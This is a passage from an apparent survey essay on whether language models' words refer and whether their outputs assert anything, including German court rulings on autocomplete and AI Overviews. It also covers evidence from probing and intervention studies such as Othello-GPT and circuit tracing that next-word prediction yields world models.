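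The second theorem concerns expressions whose value depends on context. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of small programs that check whether a number n, written in the program, is less than a number M that is hidden from the learner. M is fixed within a language and may be infinite. The learner has to represent the check and the word "True" so that δ can determine for which n they agree. It might query the oracle on many values of n, the largest of them 1,000, and find that the two agree every time.

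| n | Is n < M if M is 1,001? | Is n < M if M is infinite? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | True | True |
| 1,000 | True | True |
| 1,001 | False | True |

The learner's questions all have the same answers in both languages, so it ends up with the same representations for both. It must therefore be wrong about one of them at 1,001, where they differ. If it asks more questions, the same problem occurs at a larger number, so no learner can succeed for the whole family.

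This is an impossibility result, but its requirements are strict. The learner must never make a mistake in any of infinitely many contexts, and it must fix its representations before it knows n. If n is at most a million, the learner can find what it needs to know about M in about 20 questions by halving the range each time. Merrill and colleagues expect something similar to hold for English, but write that they "do not prove anything about natural languages".

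A person who can see and touch things would do no better with the same evidence. Even after seeing the check succeed a thousand times, they could not rule out that it fails on the next number. The theorem limits what anyone can learn from finitely many comparisons, and contact with the world would help only if it revealed M.

### Meaning as a place in a network

Piantadosi and Hill reject the idea that meaning requires reference. "Justice" is meaningful without an object to point at, and so is "perpetual motion machine", which could not have one. Their best example is the postage stamp. We can imagine stamps that are made of glass, larger than a house, or made by ants from scent, and we would still recognise them as stamps if, roughly, someone paid for them and attached them to letters to get the letters delivered. On this view, a word's meaning lies mainly in its conceptual role, which is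 its connections with other concepts such as payment and delivery. People who had these concepts wrote the training text, so a model could learn many of the connections from it.

There is some evidence that words learned from text can refer to the world. Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3, a text-only model, some colour words with the numbers computers use to produce those colours, then asked it for the numbers of other colours. GPT-3 did well. It had apparently learned from text how colours are related, so a few examples were enough for it to work out the rest.

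Piantadosi and Hill's examples show that a term can have meaning without a referent, but not that a whole vocabulary can. "Perpetual motion machine" makes sense to people who have come across machines and motion. In the same way, the usefulness of definitions doesn't show that a learner could start with nothing but a dictionary. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) similarly argues that even theories which derive meaning from inference need some interaction with the world. Piantadosi and Hill partly agree, since they treat reference as one optional part of a word's role and accept that text-only models miss some of it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that conceptual role traditionally also includes inference and the way concepts combine, so vectors that merely put similar words close together would not be enough.

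Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a pattern of relations fits too many things to fix what a word means. "A and B" is true only if A and B are both true. A circuit with two switches in a row follows the same pattern, because its lamp lights only if both are on, but the circuit does not mean "and". The objection works well for one small word, but the pattern across a vocabulary of a hundred thousand words is far more irregular and could fit far fewer things, just as an unlabelled map of Norway's coast fits no other coast.

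Even a perfect fit with the world is not enough for reference. A coffee stain that happened to match the shape of Norway's coast would not be a map of Norway, because Norway had no part in producing it. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) therefore requires both the right patterns of co-occurrence and the right causes behind them. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) argues that causes alone are not enough either, because any reference a model achieves will depend on relations among its representations.

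### Words with a history

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) begins by comparing two cases in which the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" appears. In the first, ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence, and they have said nothing. In the second, a friend called Luke sends it as a text message. Luke has read only one line about Peano, and it was false because the proof was Gödel's, but he has still said something about Peano.

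Luke can't tell Peano from Gödel, and his only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel better. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, his word still refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name traces back to Peano. They are applying externalism, the view that reference depends on facts outside the speaker's head. In Hilary Putnam's best-known case for it, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on Earth and people there have the same beliefs about what they call "water", but they refer to different liquids.

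If so, the second step of the octopus argument is wrong. The expressions in the training text have histories, and a model might inherit their reference as Luke did. Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through text on a screen. They expect most people would accept that Izzy's "Peano" refers to Peano. But Izzy is human, and people may accept this partly because they credit him with a mind.

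A system needs to do very little for its words to refer in this way. The search log behind most popular completion contains "cheapest flights from seattle" because someone typed it, so the name arguably still refers to Seattle when the table of logged queries returns it, much as it would in a photocopy. Nobody would say that the table understands anything about Seattle. Mandelkern and Linzen separate reference from understanding and ask only whether a model's words refer, not whether the model itself does. Their argument counts against the claim that the words are about nothing, but it does little to show that the model understands them.

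Sceptics reply that borrowing a word takes more than exposure to it. The philosopher Saul Kripke remarked that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would no longer be referring to the emperor. A borrower has to intend to use the word for the same thing as before. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some minimal intention may be necessary and leave open whether models can have it.

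Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that words learned from text can refer to the world. One of their reasons is that a model has a single vector for "bat", whether the text is about an animal or sports equipment. That is true only where the word enters the network. Attention then adds information from the surrounding words, so the vector soon differs between "The bat left the cave" and "She swung the bat."

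They have a better argument, which is that nothing inside a model determines which language it is using. A community could write exactly the sentences English speakers write, equally often, but mean something quite different by them. A model that learned from its texts would end up with the same parameters as one that learned from ours. An externalist can accept this, because the people on Putnam's two planets are also alike inside, and their words refer to different things because their surroundings differ.

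Another sceptical paper, *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), holds that language models circumvent the grounding problem rather than solve it, because they work with material that people have already grounded. Mandelkern and Linzen could agree with that description. People also know Peano, and most of history, only from other people's words. But they have encountered many other things directly, while a text-only model relies on other people's words for everything.

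### Selection and error

Coelho Mollo and Millière want to show that a model's inner vectors, and not just its words, can be about the world. They first set aside other links that researchers call grounding, such as those between a word and a mental image, other words, what two speakers have agreed on, or a database. When Gemini looks up a landing time in a booking email, for example, it connects words with other words. None of these links explains how a word, or anything it is linked to, refers to an actual aircraft.

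The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) gives two conditions for an inner state to refer to something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carries that information. Smoke carries information about fire but wasn't selected for doing so, so it can't be mistaken. Certain nerve cells in the brain's visual system meet both conditions. Evolution favoured them for detecting edges, so it is an error when one fires and there is no edge.

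Text carries information about the world indirectly, through the people who wrote it. For selection, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mostly on the further training that makes chatbots more accurate. Suppose some inner state helps a model answer "Canberra" when users ask for the capital of Australia. Training for accuracy strengthens that state because Canberra is the capital. They suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text may be enough in narrow domains such as board games.

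The argument is weakest where human raters decide what counts as accurate, because training then selects directly for what the raters believe and only indirectly for what is true. If they all believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would favour "Sydney". The problem is smaller where the check doesn't depend on opinion, as when a computer runs the code a model has written. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that a direct link to the world is the only kind of grounding that matters here, but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

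When Coelho Mollo and Millière summarised their argument on a philosophy blog, one reader objected that a thermometer also corresponds to the temperature and understands nothing. Another asked how a language model differs from a simple industrial controller, which engineers also adjust until it works. These comparisons show that the two conditions are easy to meet, but they don't refute the account, which isn't a theory of understanding and could allow that a controller represents temperature. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that what a model represents may not match any human concept. A vector that becomes active whenever a text mentions meetings might track something broader or stranger that helps with prediction.

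### Pictures, feedback and action

Bender and Koller limited their argument to systems that learn from form alone, and they accepted that other data could teach a system some meaning. Developers of the leading 2026 models also train them on images, on human judgments of their answers and on the results of their actions, so the argument as it stands no longer applies to these models.

A model trained on millions of captioned pictures can learn vectors that place the word "coconut" near images of coconuts. It could then pick out a coconut in a photograph, which Bender and Koller said the octopus could not do. A search box that accepts photographs requires this ability. Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that pictures are enough. They imagine an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a model that learns to predict the recordings. Its word for "coconut" would be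 linked to the sight, the weight and the taste, but the model would still have only recordings to work from. Research on children also suggests that pictures may not be what a model trained on text lacks. Bender and Koller mention Dutch children who did not learn German from watching German television. The screen showed them what the words were about but gave them no one to interact with.

Human feedback supplies some of that interaction, but raters can be wrong. Physical action provides a check that depends less on opinion. Google's Gemini Robotics models and Physical Intelligence's models learn from camera images, instructions, and a robot's joint positions and movements. If such a robot reaches for the coconut and misses, it has failed, whatever anyone thinks of its performance. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this kind of training favours certain inner states because they help the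 robot change its surroundings as intended. They still think that reference doesn't require a body, and that attaching an already trained language model to a robot isn't enough to produce it.

An agent needs no body to affect many of the things that emails are about. It can cancel a hotel booking by sending a message, and if it cancels the wrong one, the hotel's records will show the mistake. Whether such outcomes ground the model's own vectors depends on whether they feed back into its training. If the model's parameters stay fixed while the agent works, the correction may exist only in the agent's notes or in the calendar it consults. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open whether meaning then belongs to the language model or to the whole system of model, memory and tools.

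Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist, argued in 2023 that thought experiments alone should not decide such matters. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), she proposed that researchers examine a model's representations to see whether they have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide. For the agent with the hotel booking, researchers would look for an internal state that distinguishes a live booking from a cancelled one, then check whether altering that state changes the agent's next message.

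## Whether a suggested reply or search asserts anything

Words can refer to real people and places without anyone using them to make a claim. Smart Reply may show a button labelled "Sorry, I can't make it" under an invitation, even if the user is free that evening and never taps it. Courts have had to consider a similar question about search, because some of Google's completions and AI-written summaries have linked people and companies with fraud.

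### Sentence meaning, speaker meaning and assertion

A sentence's meaning depends on its language. "I have an early start tomorrow" means that the speaker has to get up early. Someone who says this in reply to a party invitation probably also means that they aren't coming, but that isn't part of the sentence's meaning.

The philosopher Paul Grice explained this second kind of meaning, speaker meaning, in "Meaning" (1957). As Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, summarise his account, a speaker means something by an utterance only if the speaker intends

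1. to produce some effect in a hearer, such as a belief, and
2. to produce it partly through the hearer's recognition of that intention.

One of Grice's examples shows why he needed the second condition. Someone plants another man's handkerchief at a crime scene so that the police will suspect its owner. The plan works only if the police don't recognise the intention behind it, so this person misleads them without telling them anything.

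The guest with the early start asserts only that they have to get up early. If that is true and they come to the party after all, they may have misled the host, but they haven't lied. Green and Michel describe asserting as committing oneself to the truth of what one says. Others can then accuse the speaker of a mistake if it is false, or of something worse if it is a lie. An actor who says on stage that he knew Yorick makes no such commitment.

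### The button and the tap

Before the user taps "Sorry, I can't make it", the sentence has its ordinary English meaning, but the "I" doesn't yet refer to anyone, like the message in an unsold sympathy card. Smart Reply showed "Sure, I'll be there." and a refusal side by side. Asserting both would be a contradiction, but offering them as options is not. The refusal was often included only because the engineers had written a rule requiring one.

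The user asserts the reply by sending it. If they are free that evening, they have lied, even though they didn't write the reply. An accidental tap is harder to classify. The user intended nothing, so on Grice's account they meant nothing by it. But the host may give their seat to someone else, and it is up to the user to correct the mistake, so someone who defines assertion by commitment could say that the user asserted something by accident.

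"Sorry" is also an apology. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz say that people apologise to express remorse, take responsibility and repair trust, and that there are reasons to think chatbots can do none of these things. A user who sends the reply can take responsibility for declining, even without feeling regret.

With the longer Suggested Replies, users may assert things they have not read. Vox's *Hey Google, stop trying to write my emails!* describes a suggested draft to a writer's literary agent that included ideas for a book and the writer's feelings about a new job. If the writer had sent it unread, the agent could still reasonably have taken it as the writer's own account of those feelings. Stanford HAI's *When AI Writes Your Email* (2020) compares such tools to Cyrano de Bergerac, who wrote love letters for a friend, though the promises in them were the friend's because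 he signed them.

### "Scientology" and "fraud"

A user who selects a completion only enters a search, so the words never become the user's statement to someone else. Google says on its help page that predictions "aren't assertions of facts or opinions", but admits that people may perceive them that way. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) ruled on such a case on 14 May 2013.

The plaintiffs were a company that sold food supplements and cosmetics, and its founder, whom the judgment calls R.S. In May 2010, R.S. found that when he typed his name, Google suggested adding "Scientology" or "Betrug", the German word for fraud. He said he had nothing to do with either and that no search result linked him to them. The suggestions disappeared after he and the company obtained an interim injunction. The plaintiffs then sued for a lasting ban and their legal costs, and R.S. also wanted compensation.

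Two courts in Cologne rejected their claims. The higher court reasoned that an average user would learn from the completions only that other people had searched for these words together, or that the words appeared on linked pages. Since that was true, R.S. had to accept it.

In the BGH's *Google "Autocomplete"* (2013), the judges held that the completions conveyed that there was a real connection between R.S. and fraud. They asked what a reasonable and unprejudiced reader would take the completions to mean. Google suggests frequent combinations because these often help users, so users expect the added word to have something to do with the name, or at least think it possible. For the purposes of the appeal, the judges assumed that there was no such connection, as R.S. maintained.

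This reading depends on the audience rather than on anyone's intentions, so it doesn't require a speaker in Grice's sense. Oddly, it also means that people's questions can produce what looks like an answer. A search is usually a question, and many people may have typed "R.S. Betrug" to find out whether a rumour was true. Autocomplete counted those searches and turned them into a suggestion that looked like an answer. The Cologne court correctly described what the program had counted, but the BGH probably had the better account of what users would think.

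Kay Oberbeck of Google objected that the company should not be responsible for its users' search terms, according to *Liability for Algorithm Design & Big Data (Google Auto-complete)*. But users had typed those terms into a search box, and Google showed those terms to other people. The BGH treated the completions as Google's own content because Google's program, not a third party, had put the words together.

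The judges nevertheless limited Google's duty. They considered developing such software legitimate and thought that checking every suggestion in advance would make autocomplete impossible or unreasonably difficult to run. Google therefore generally has to act only once it knows of a violation. If someone reports an unlawful completion, Google must prevent such violations in future. The BGH sent the case back to Cologne, where the court found that Google had removed "Betrug" quickly enough to meet this duty, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reports.

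### False statements in AI summaries

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that a language model writes above some search results. In January 2026, a Munich publishing house found one that appeared on searches for its name with "Betrugsmasche" (scam), a word that autocomplete suggested adding. According to the overview, the publisher lured customers into unwanted subscriptions, often changed its name and ignored written enquiries. The publisher said that the model had mixed in information about other companies.

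Google argued in court that the disputed statements in its AI Overview were not its "claims". It said it was only displaying other people's information automatically, and would be liable only after being made aware of an obvious violation. LG München I (2026), a regional court, rejected this on 28 May and banned most of the statements. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* summarises the court's reasons: the overview was in its own words, it contained claims that were in none of its sources, and treating it like a list of search results would leave the victims of invented claims with no legal remedy.

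Unlike the BGH in 2013, the Munich court held Google directly liable. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that earlier courts did not require search engines to check everything because the internet would be unusable without search engines. The Munich judges thought people could manage without AI Overviews because ordinary links already let them find information. They also rejected the argument that users should have checked the overview themselves.

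Four days later, a Berlin court reached a different result in a trademark case. A maker of branded perfumes had objected to AI texts that pointed users to cheaper imitations. According to SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), the court found that the texts largely repeated the search results and linked each statement to its source, so Google was not using the trademarks in its own advertising. The Munich overview had added claims and advice of its own.

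The table lists these rulings and four others. Vetrugno is the source for the Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm rulings, and Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) is the source for the American one.

| Court and date | Area of law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, 10 September 2025 | Competition | Accepted in principle that companies can be liable for AI output |
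| Hamburg, 23 September 2025 | Personality rights | Applied these rights to a chatbot's false statement |
| Hamm, 12 May 2026 | Unfair competition | Recognised a similar duty and allowed an appeal to the BGH |
| Munich, 28 May 2026 | A company's personality rights | Interim injunction against Google, which said in June that it would appeal |
| Berlin, 1 June 2026 | Trademarks | Google did not use the trademarks itself |
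| United States, 24 July 2026 | Defamation | Google failed to end activist Robby Starbuck's lawsuit, which could therefore continue |

Google announced its appeal two weeks after the Munich judgment, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Vetrugno sees the German courts converging on the view that companies are responsible for what their AI systems write. That fairly describes four of the five German rulings, but the BGH has not yet decided the question for AI-written text.

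### Why a machine might be unable to assert

A court can hold Google responsible for a sentence without deciding whether Google, the language model or nobody asserted it. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, collect the main reasons for denying that chatbots assert anything. To assert a sentence, a speaker arguably has to understand it, be capable of believing it, and have intentions about what the hearer will believe. The speaker must also be subject to the norms of assertion, such as the rule against saying what one believes to be false.

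Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, develop the last of these reasons. The first of their two requirements for assertion is that the system's outputs have the function of describing how things are. A model trained only to predict text doesn't meet this requirement, but further training for correctness may give its outputs that function. Smart Reply suggests what a user might want to send and autocomplete predicts what a user wants to search for, so neither seems to meet the requirement, though an AI Overview is a better candidate.

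The second requirement is that others can sanction the system for false statements. Williams and Bayne explain that people must be able to keep track of the system's credibility, the system must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough reports, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People can track its reliability and it responds to their complaints, but it still doesn't seem to assert that the temperature is 20 degrees. Butlin and Viebahn think this is because nothing is bad for the thermometer. They see little reason to believe that current chatbots are conscious or care about anything, so they conclude that chatbots can't make assertions either.

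This explains well why the thermometer doesn't assert, but there could be other explanations. The thermometer also can't give reasons for its reading, or withdraw it when someone points out that it is hanging in the sun. A chatbot can often do both, so someone who thinks assertion depends on these abilities can agree about the thermometer and still think the chatbot asserts things.

### Speaking for someone else

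Another view is that machines speak on behalf of people or organisations. Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, argued that programs can compose original messages, but that ultimate responsibility for them lies with people or companies, or with nobody, and not with the machines. Williams and Bayne retell his example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The father is responsible for the request she makes.

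Green and Michel develop this idea in detail. In one of their examples, a city's computer detects a car travelling at 100 km/h in an 80 km/h zone and sends the driver a demand for 50 euros. The city is already committed to fining everyone who drives that fast, and the letter applies this commitment to one driver. Green and Michel doubt that such a simple program asserts anything. But they argue that a robot police officer that could question drivers and choose between a fine and a warning would make assertions on the city's behalf. It wouldn't need Grice's second intention, because it would be acting within commitments the city had already made.

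Their account fits an email agent quite well. If a user tells an agent to decline every invitation for Friday, the user has committed to the agent's writing "Sorry, I can't make it" to a colleague who invites them to a Friday meeting, but not to its declining a meeting on Thursday. The account fits the Munich overview badly, because Google had never committed itself to any view of the publisher.

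Williams and Bayne report a more general difficulty raised by Butlin and Viebahn. Someone who reads out another person's script asserts nothing. A representative who is free to choose the words asserts what the other person thinks, but needs the same abilities as any other speaker. If chatbots are like the script reader, the account leaves out how much they contribute. If they are like the representative, its defenders have to show that chatbots have those abilities.

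Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, also thinks that treating chatbots as representatives leaves no one responsible for some of their statements. He thinks that either chatbots don't really speak or people need a broader notion of responsibility. The Munich judges dealt with the practical side of this problem by holding Google responsible for a system it had introduced and controlled.

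### Assertion by degrees

Williams and Bayne suggest that chatbots are "proto-asserters". A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day seems to be doing something like asserting that she went to the zoo, although she has only a limited grasp of other people's beliefs and of the norms of assertion. Chatbots have a different mix of the relevant abilities. For example, they explain and retract statements better than a toddler does, but the studies from 2023 and 2024 that Williams and Bayne cite found that chatbots reason unreliably about other people's beliefs.

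Green and Michel had already objected to the idea of partial speech acts, because promising, betting and asserting don't seem to come in degrees. This is convincing for a bet, which someone has either made or not. It is less convincing for abilities, because a child can gradually become able to assert things even if each assertion is all or nothing.

### Assertion and understanding

The Munich judges treated the text written by Google's model as a statement, but they attributed the statement to Google, so their ruling doesn't imply that the model understands what it writes. The BGH had already found a damaging message in completions that a table of counts could have produced. Green and Michel compare such messages to the bright skin of a poisonous frog, which warns predators. A harmless mutant with the same skin gives a false signal without lying or understanding anything about poison.

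Failing to assert something doesn't show a lack of understanding either. A court interpreter who translates a witness's "I never met him" understands the sentence but makes no claim about whom she has met. If Butlin and Viebahn are right that chatbots can't assert anything because nothing is at stake for them, how well chatbots understand the words is still an open question.

A follower of Brandom could reply that the interpreter makes assertions outside the courtroom, and that a system that could never commit itself to anything would not fully understand any sentence. Small children are a better test of this reply than the interpreter, because a one-year-old who fetches her shoes when her father asks has understood something of what he said, months before she can make a claim.

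## Whether good prediction requires a model of the world

Some researchers argue that learning to predict the next word is enough to make a language model learn about the world, because it could not predict well without that knowledge. Researchers can test this idea by looking inside networks for a world model, meaning internal states that track the things a text describes and that the network uses to produce its output.

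### The argument

The reasoning has three steps:

1. To predict text well enough, a system has to keep track of what produced it, such as the events it describes and the aims of the people in it.
2. Training changes a network in ways that improve its predictions.
3. So enough training gives a network inner states that track those things.

Henderson and colleagues relied on a version of the first step for Smart Reply in 2017, but they stated it as an assumption ("if we assume"). Their tests measured accuracy, clicks and speed, and could not show whether the assumption was true.

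In March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, said outright that a network that learns to predict many kinds of internet text is learning "a world model", because text is "a projection of the world". *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023) contains the transcript. His best-known example, which *Can LLMs Reason by Predicting the Next Word?* also transcribes, is a detective novel. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and begins to name the murderer. To predict the next word, a reader has to work out who did it from the clues and the characters' intentions.

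Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gives a similar answer to people who call language models glorified autocomplete. He accepts that the models predict the next word, but says that doing this very well requires understanding what has been said. His reply shows a weakness in the phrase, which describes a task but not how the models do it. Most popular completion can finish "cheapest flights from" by looking it up in a table of past searches, while a large language model can finish it without one.

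Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, objected in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that predicting words is not the same as believing anything. A model may have learned that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but that is a fact about text rather than geography. He allows that prediction may involve sophisticated inner mechanisms. But he thinks a belief must be open to correction by the world, and a model that only continues text cannot check where Burundi is.

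Shanahan is right that a high probability for "Burundi" is not a belief. But the conclusion of the three-step argument is about inner states, and a network could have something like a map of Africa without having beliefs in his sense. His objection is also weaker against a 2026 agent that can look up Burundi and correct its answer. Whether the network relies on a map or a remembered phrase is a separate question, and we can't answer it from the training task alone.

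### Shortcuts that predict as well

The detective novel shows what a perfect predictor would need, but training may stop far short of perfection. Suppose a model has narrowed the murderer down to six equally likely suspects, so it gives the right name a probability of 1/6. Solving the case would raise this to 1. In a novel of 90,000 words, the logarithm of the model's perplexity would fall by

log 6 ÷ 90,000 ≈ 0.00002

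The perplexity would fall by about 0.002%. A model could therefore predict the text of novels very well and still be very bad at solving the crimes in them. Defenders of the argument can reply that keeping track of characters also helps predict thousands of other words, such as the name of whoever is speaking, so the benefits add up. That is plausible, but it makes the first step a claim about what usually helps in training, and a simpler method might help nearly as much.

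*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example based on Connect Four, a game in which players drop discs into seven columns. In the paper's version, each column holds 1,000 discs and play continues until the board is full. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random would suggest a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

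They also prove that a program which is right about every possible next move in every position must allow exactly the games that the rules allow. So in a world with fixed rules, perfect prediction guarantees that a system behaves as if it had the right model, but almost perfect prediction guarantees very little. Even perfect prediction guarantees only the behaviour, since a large enough lookup table like Block's would also predict perfectly.

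### The board inside Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues looked for a world model in a network that had learned the board game Othello (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, which makes the trapped discs change colour. The researchers trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave it lists of moves such as "E6" and no information about the board or the rules.

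After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. To check that it wasn't repeating memorised games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still 0.02%.

They then trained probes, which are separate, usually simple programs that read some fact from a network's inner states. Each probe took the 512 numbers that Othello-GPT had computed after a move and predicted whether a particular square was empty, black or white. A linear probe multiplies the numbers by learned weights and adds them up to get a score for each answer. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer between the numbers and the scores, so it can detect more complicated patterns.

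The table gives the lowest percentage of squares that each kind of probe got wrong at any layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The comparison with an untrained network matters because a powerful enough probe could work out the board itself, using the information about the moves that even a network with random parameters preserves. The nonlinear probe did poorly on the untrained network, so its success with Othello-GPT depended on what that network had learned.

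Linear probes failed mainly because researchers trained them to distinguish black discs from white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that a linear probe works if it has to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models. Using a method that needs no labelled examples, Yuan and Søgaard recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy and found that the models had learned similar board features.

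### Changing the board

A successful probe shows that a network contains certain information, but it doesn't show that the network uses it. A car's speedometer tracks the car's speed, but pushing the needle to 100 doesn't make the car go faster. To find out whether an internal state affects the output, researchers have to change that state and see whether the output changes, a method called intervention.

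Li and colleagues changed the inner board one square at a time. For example, they altered Othello-GPT's inner state until the probe read E6 as black instead of white. They adjusted the state x step by step:

x ← x − α × ∂L/∂x

L measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board, and α is the size of each step. This works like ordinary training, except that it changes the network's current state instead of its parameters. The list of moves also stayed the same. If the network used the inner board, its predictions should now follow the rules for the altered position rather than the position those moves led to.

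The researchers counted missing legal moves and predicted illegal moves as errors. In 1,000 ordinary positions, the original predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors when judged by the altered board, and the intervention reduced this to 0.12. In another 1,000 positions that cannot arise in legal play, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Othello-GPT could not have copied its moves for these positions from a similar game, because no such game exists.

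This is strong evidence that training on prediction can produce a world model, at least for a small board game. But the quality of that model depends on the training games. Vafa and colleagues found that a version trained on championship games usually failed to treat two openings alike when they led to the same board position, while the version trained on random games did well.

A network may also learn only the parts of the board that help with the next move. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) took a network that had learned to predict Othello moves and trained it further to output the whole board. It often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. They describe this as recovering "enough of" the board. Even the best nonlinear probe of Othello-GPT, which had an error rate of 1.7% per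 square, would misread about one of the board's 64 squares on average.

### Places and dates in a language model

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta trained on ordinary text, unlike Othello-GPT, which was trained on no English at all. They entered place names such as "Los Angeles" and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal states. For people, works of art and news headlines, they trained the probes to predict a date.

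The table shows the largest model's results on names left out of the probes' training data. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average.

| Names | Number of names | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Places around the world | 39,585 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures, by year of death | 37,539 | 0.835 |
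| Songs, films and books, by release date | 31,321 | 0.885 |
| News headlines, by date | 28,389 | 0.746 |

Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe could score well even if the model had no map. If the model stored only which country each place is in, the probe could learn from its training examples where France is and put every French town in the middle of it. To test for this, the researchers trained probes with one country left out at a time.

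Gurnee and Tegmark measured the error for each place as the proportion of other places that the probe put closer to the place's true location than it put the place itself. Random guessing would score 0.5. The average error was 0.071 when the probe had been trained on other places in the same country and 0.164 when it had not. The probes tended to put a country left out of training in the right direction relative to others, but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this "weak evidence" that the model has learned more about location than which country a place is in.

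They also looked for signs that Llama-2 used this information. In a smaller model, they found a single neuron, one of the network's basic units, whose activity varied with the release date of a work. They gave the model the name of a song, film or book followed by "was written in 19", and found that fixing the neuron's activity at different values changed the decade the model predicted. This is evidence that the model uses its information about dates, but it doesn't show that the model uses its map of the world when, for example, it recommends a route from Seattle to Vancouver.

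### Dallas, Austin and a planned rhyme

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic. The researchers used a method called circuit tracing, which replaces parts of the network with a substitute that is easier to interpret. The substitute is built from features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable ideas. The researchers then trace how features contribute to one another as the model produces an answer.

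Researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The question still mentioned Dallas, so a link between Dallas and Austin learned from texts that mention both cities cannot explain the new answer.

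Another test concerned rhyming couplets. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a line ending in "rabbit". Although the model predicts one word at a time, Lindsey and colleagues found that features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit", were already active before the second line began. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

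These interventions weaken the view that a system trained to predict the next word cannot look beyond it, but they don't show how often the model looks ahead. The researchers traced individual examples through a simplified substitute for the network and got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Good directions from a bad map

Vafa and colleagues wanted to compare a network's model of the world with the real world, so they used records of taxi rides in Manhattan to generate routes. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "N" and "NE". They trained transformers to predict the next direction without giving them the street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One transformer learned from the shortest routes, another from nearly shortest routes that allowed for traffic, and a third from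 routes that wandered at random.

All three networks gave good directions, and the first found the shortest route for 97% of new trips. Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks treated different routes to the same place consistently. If two taxis reach the same corner by different streets and have the same destination, every legal way for one to continue is also legal for the other. A network with a coherent map should therefore allow the same continuations for both.

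They also forced the networks to take detours by sometimes replacing a network's chosen turn with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. The table shows how the three transformers did.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Same continuations from the same place | Valid route with 1% of turns replaced | Valid route with 75% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 10% | 66% | 0% |
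| Nearly shortest | Nearly 100% | 5% | 64% | 0% |
| Random | Nearly 100% | 50% | 100% | 51% |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that best fitted the directions from the random-wandering network. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers to cross other streets. When they added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as the network's own mistakes, the map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the network had not learned the city's true layout.

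They applied a similar test to large language models with puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it usually gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were possible, and it scored only 0.21 out of 1 on this test.

### Lost with a good map

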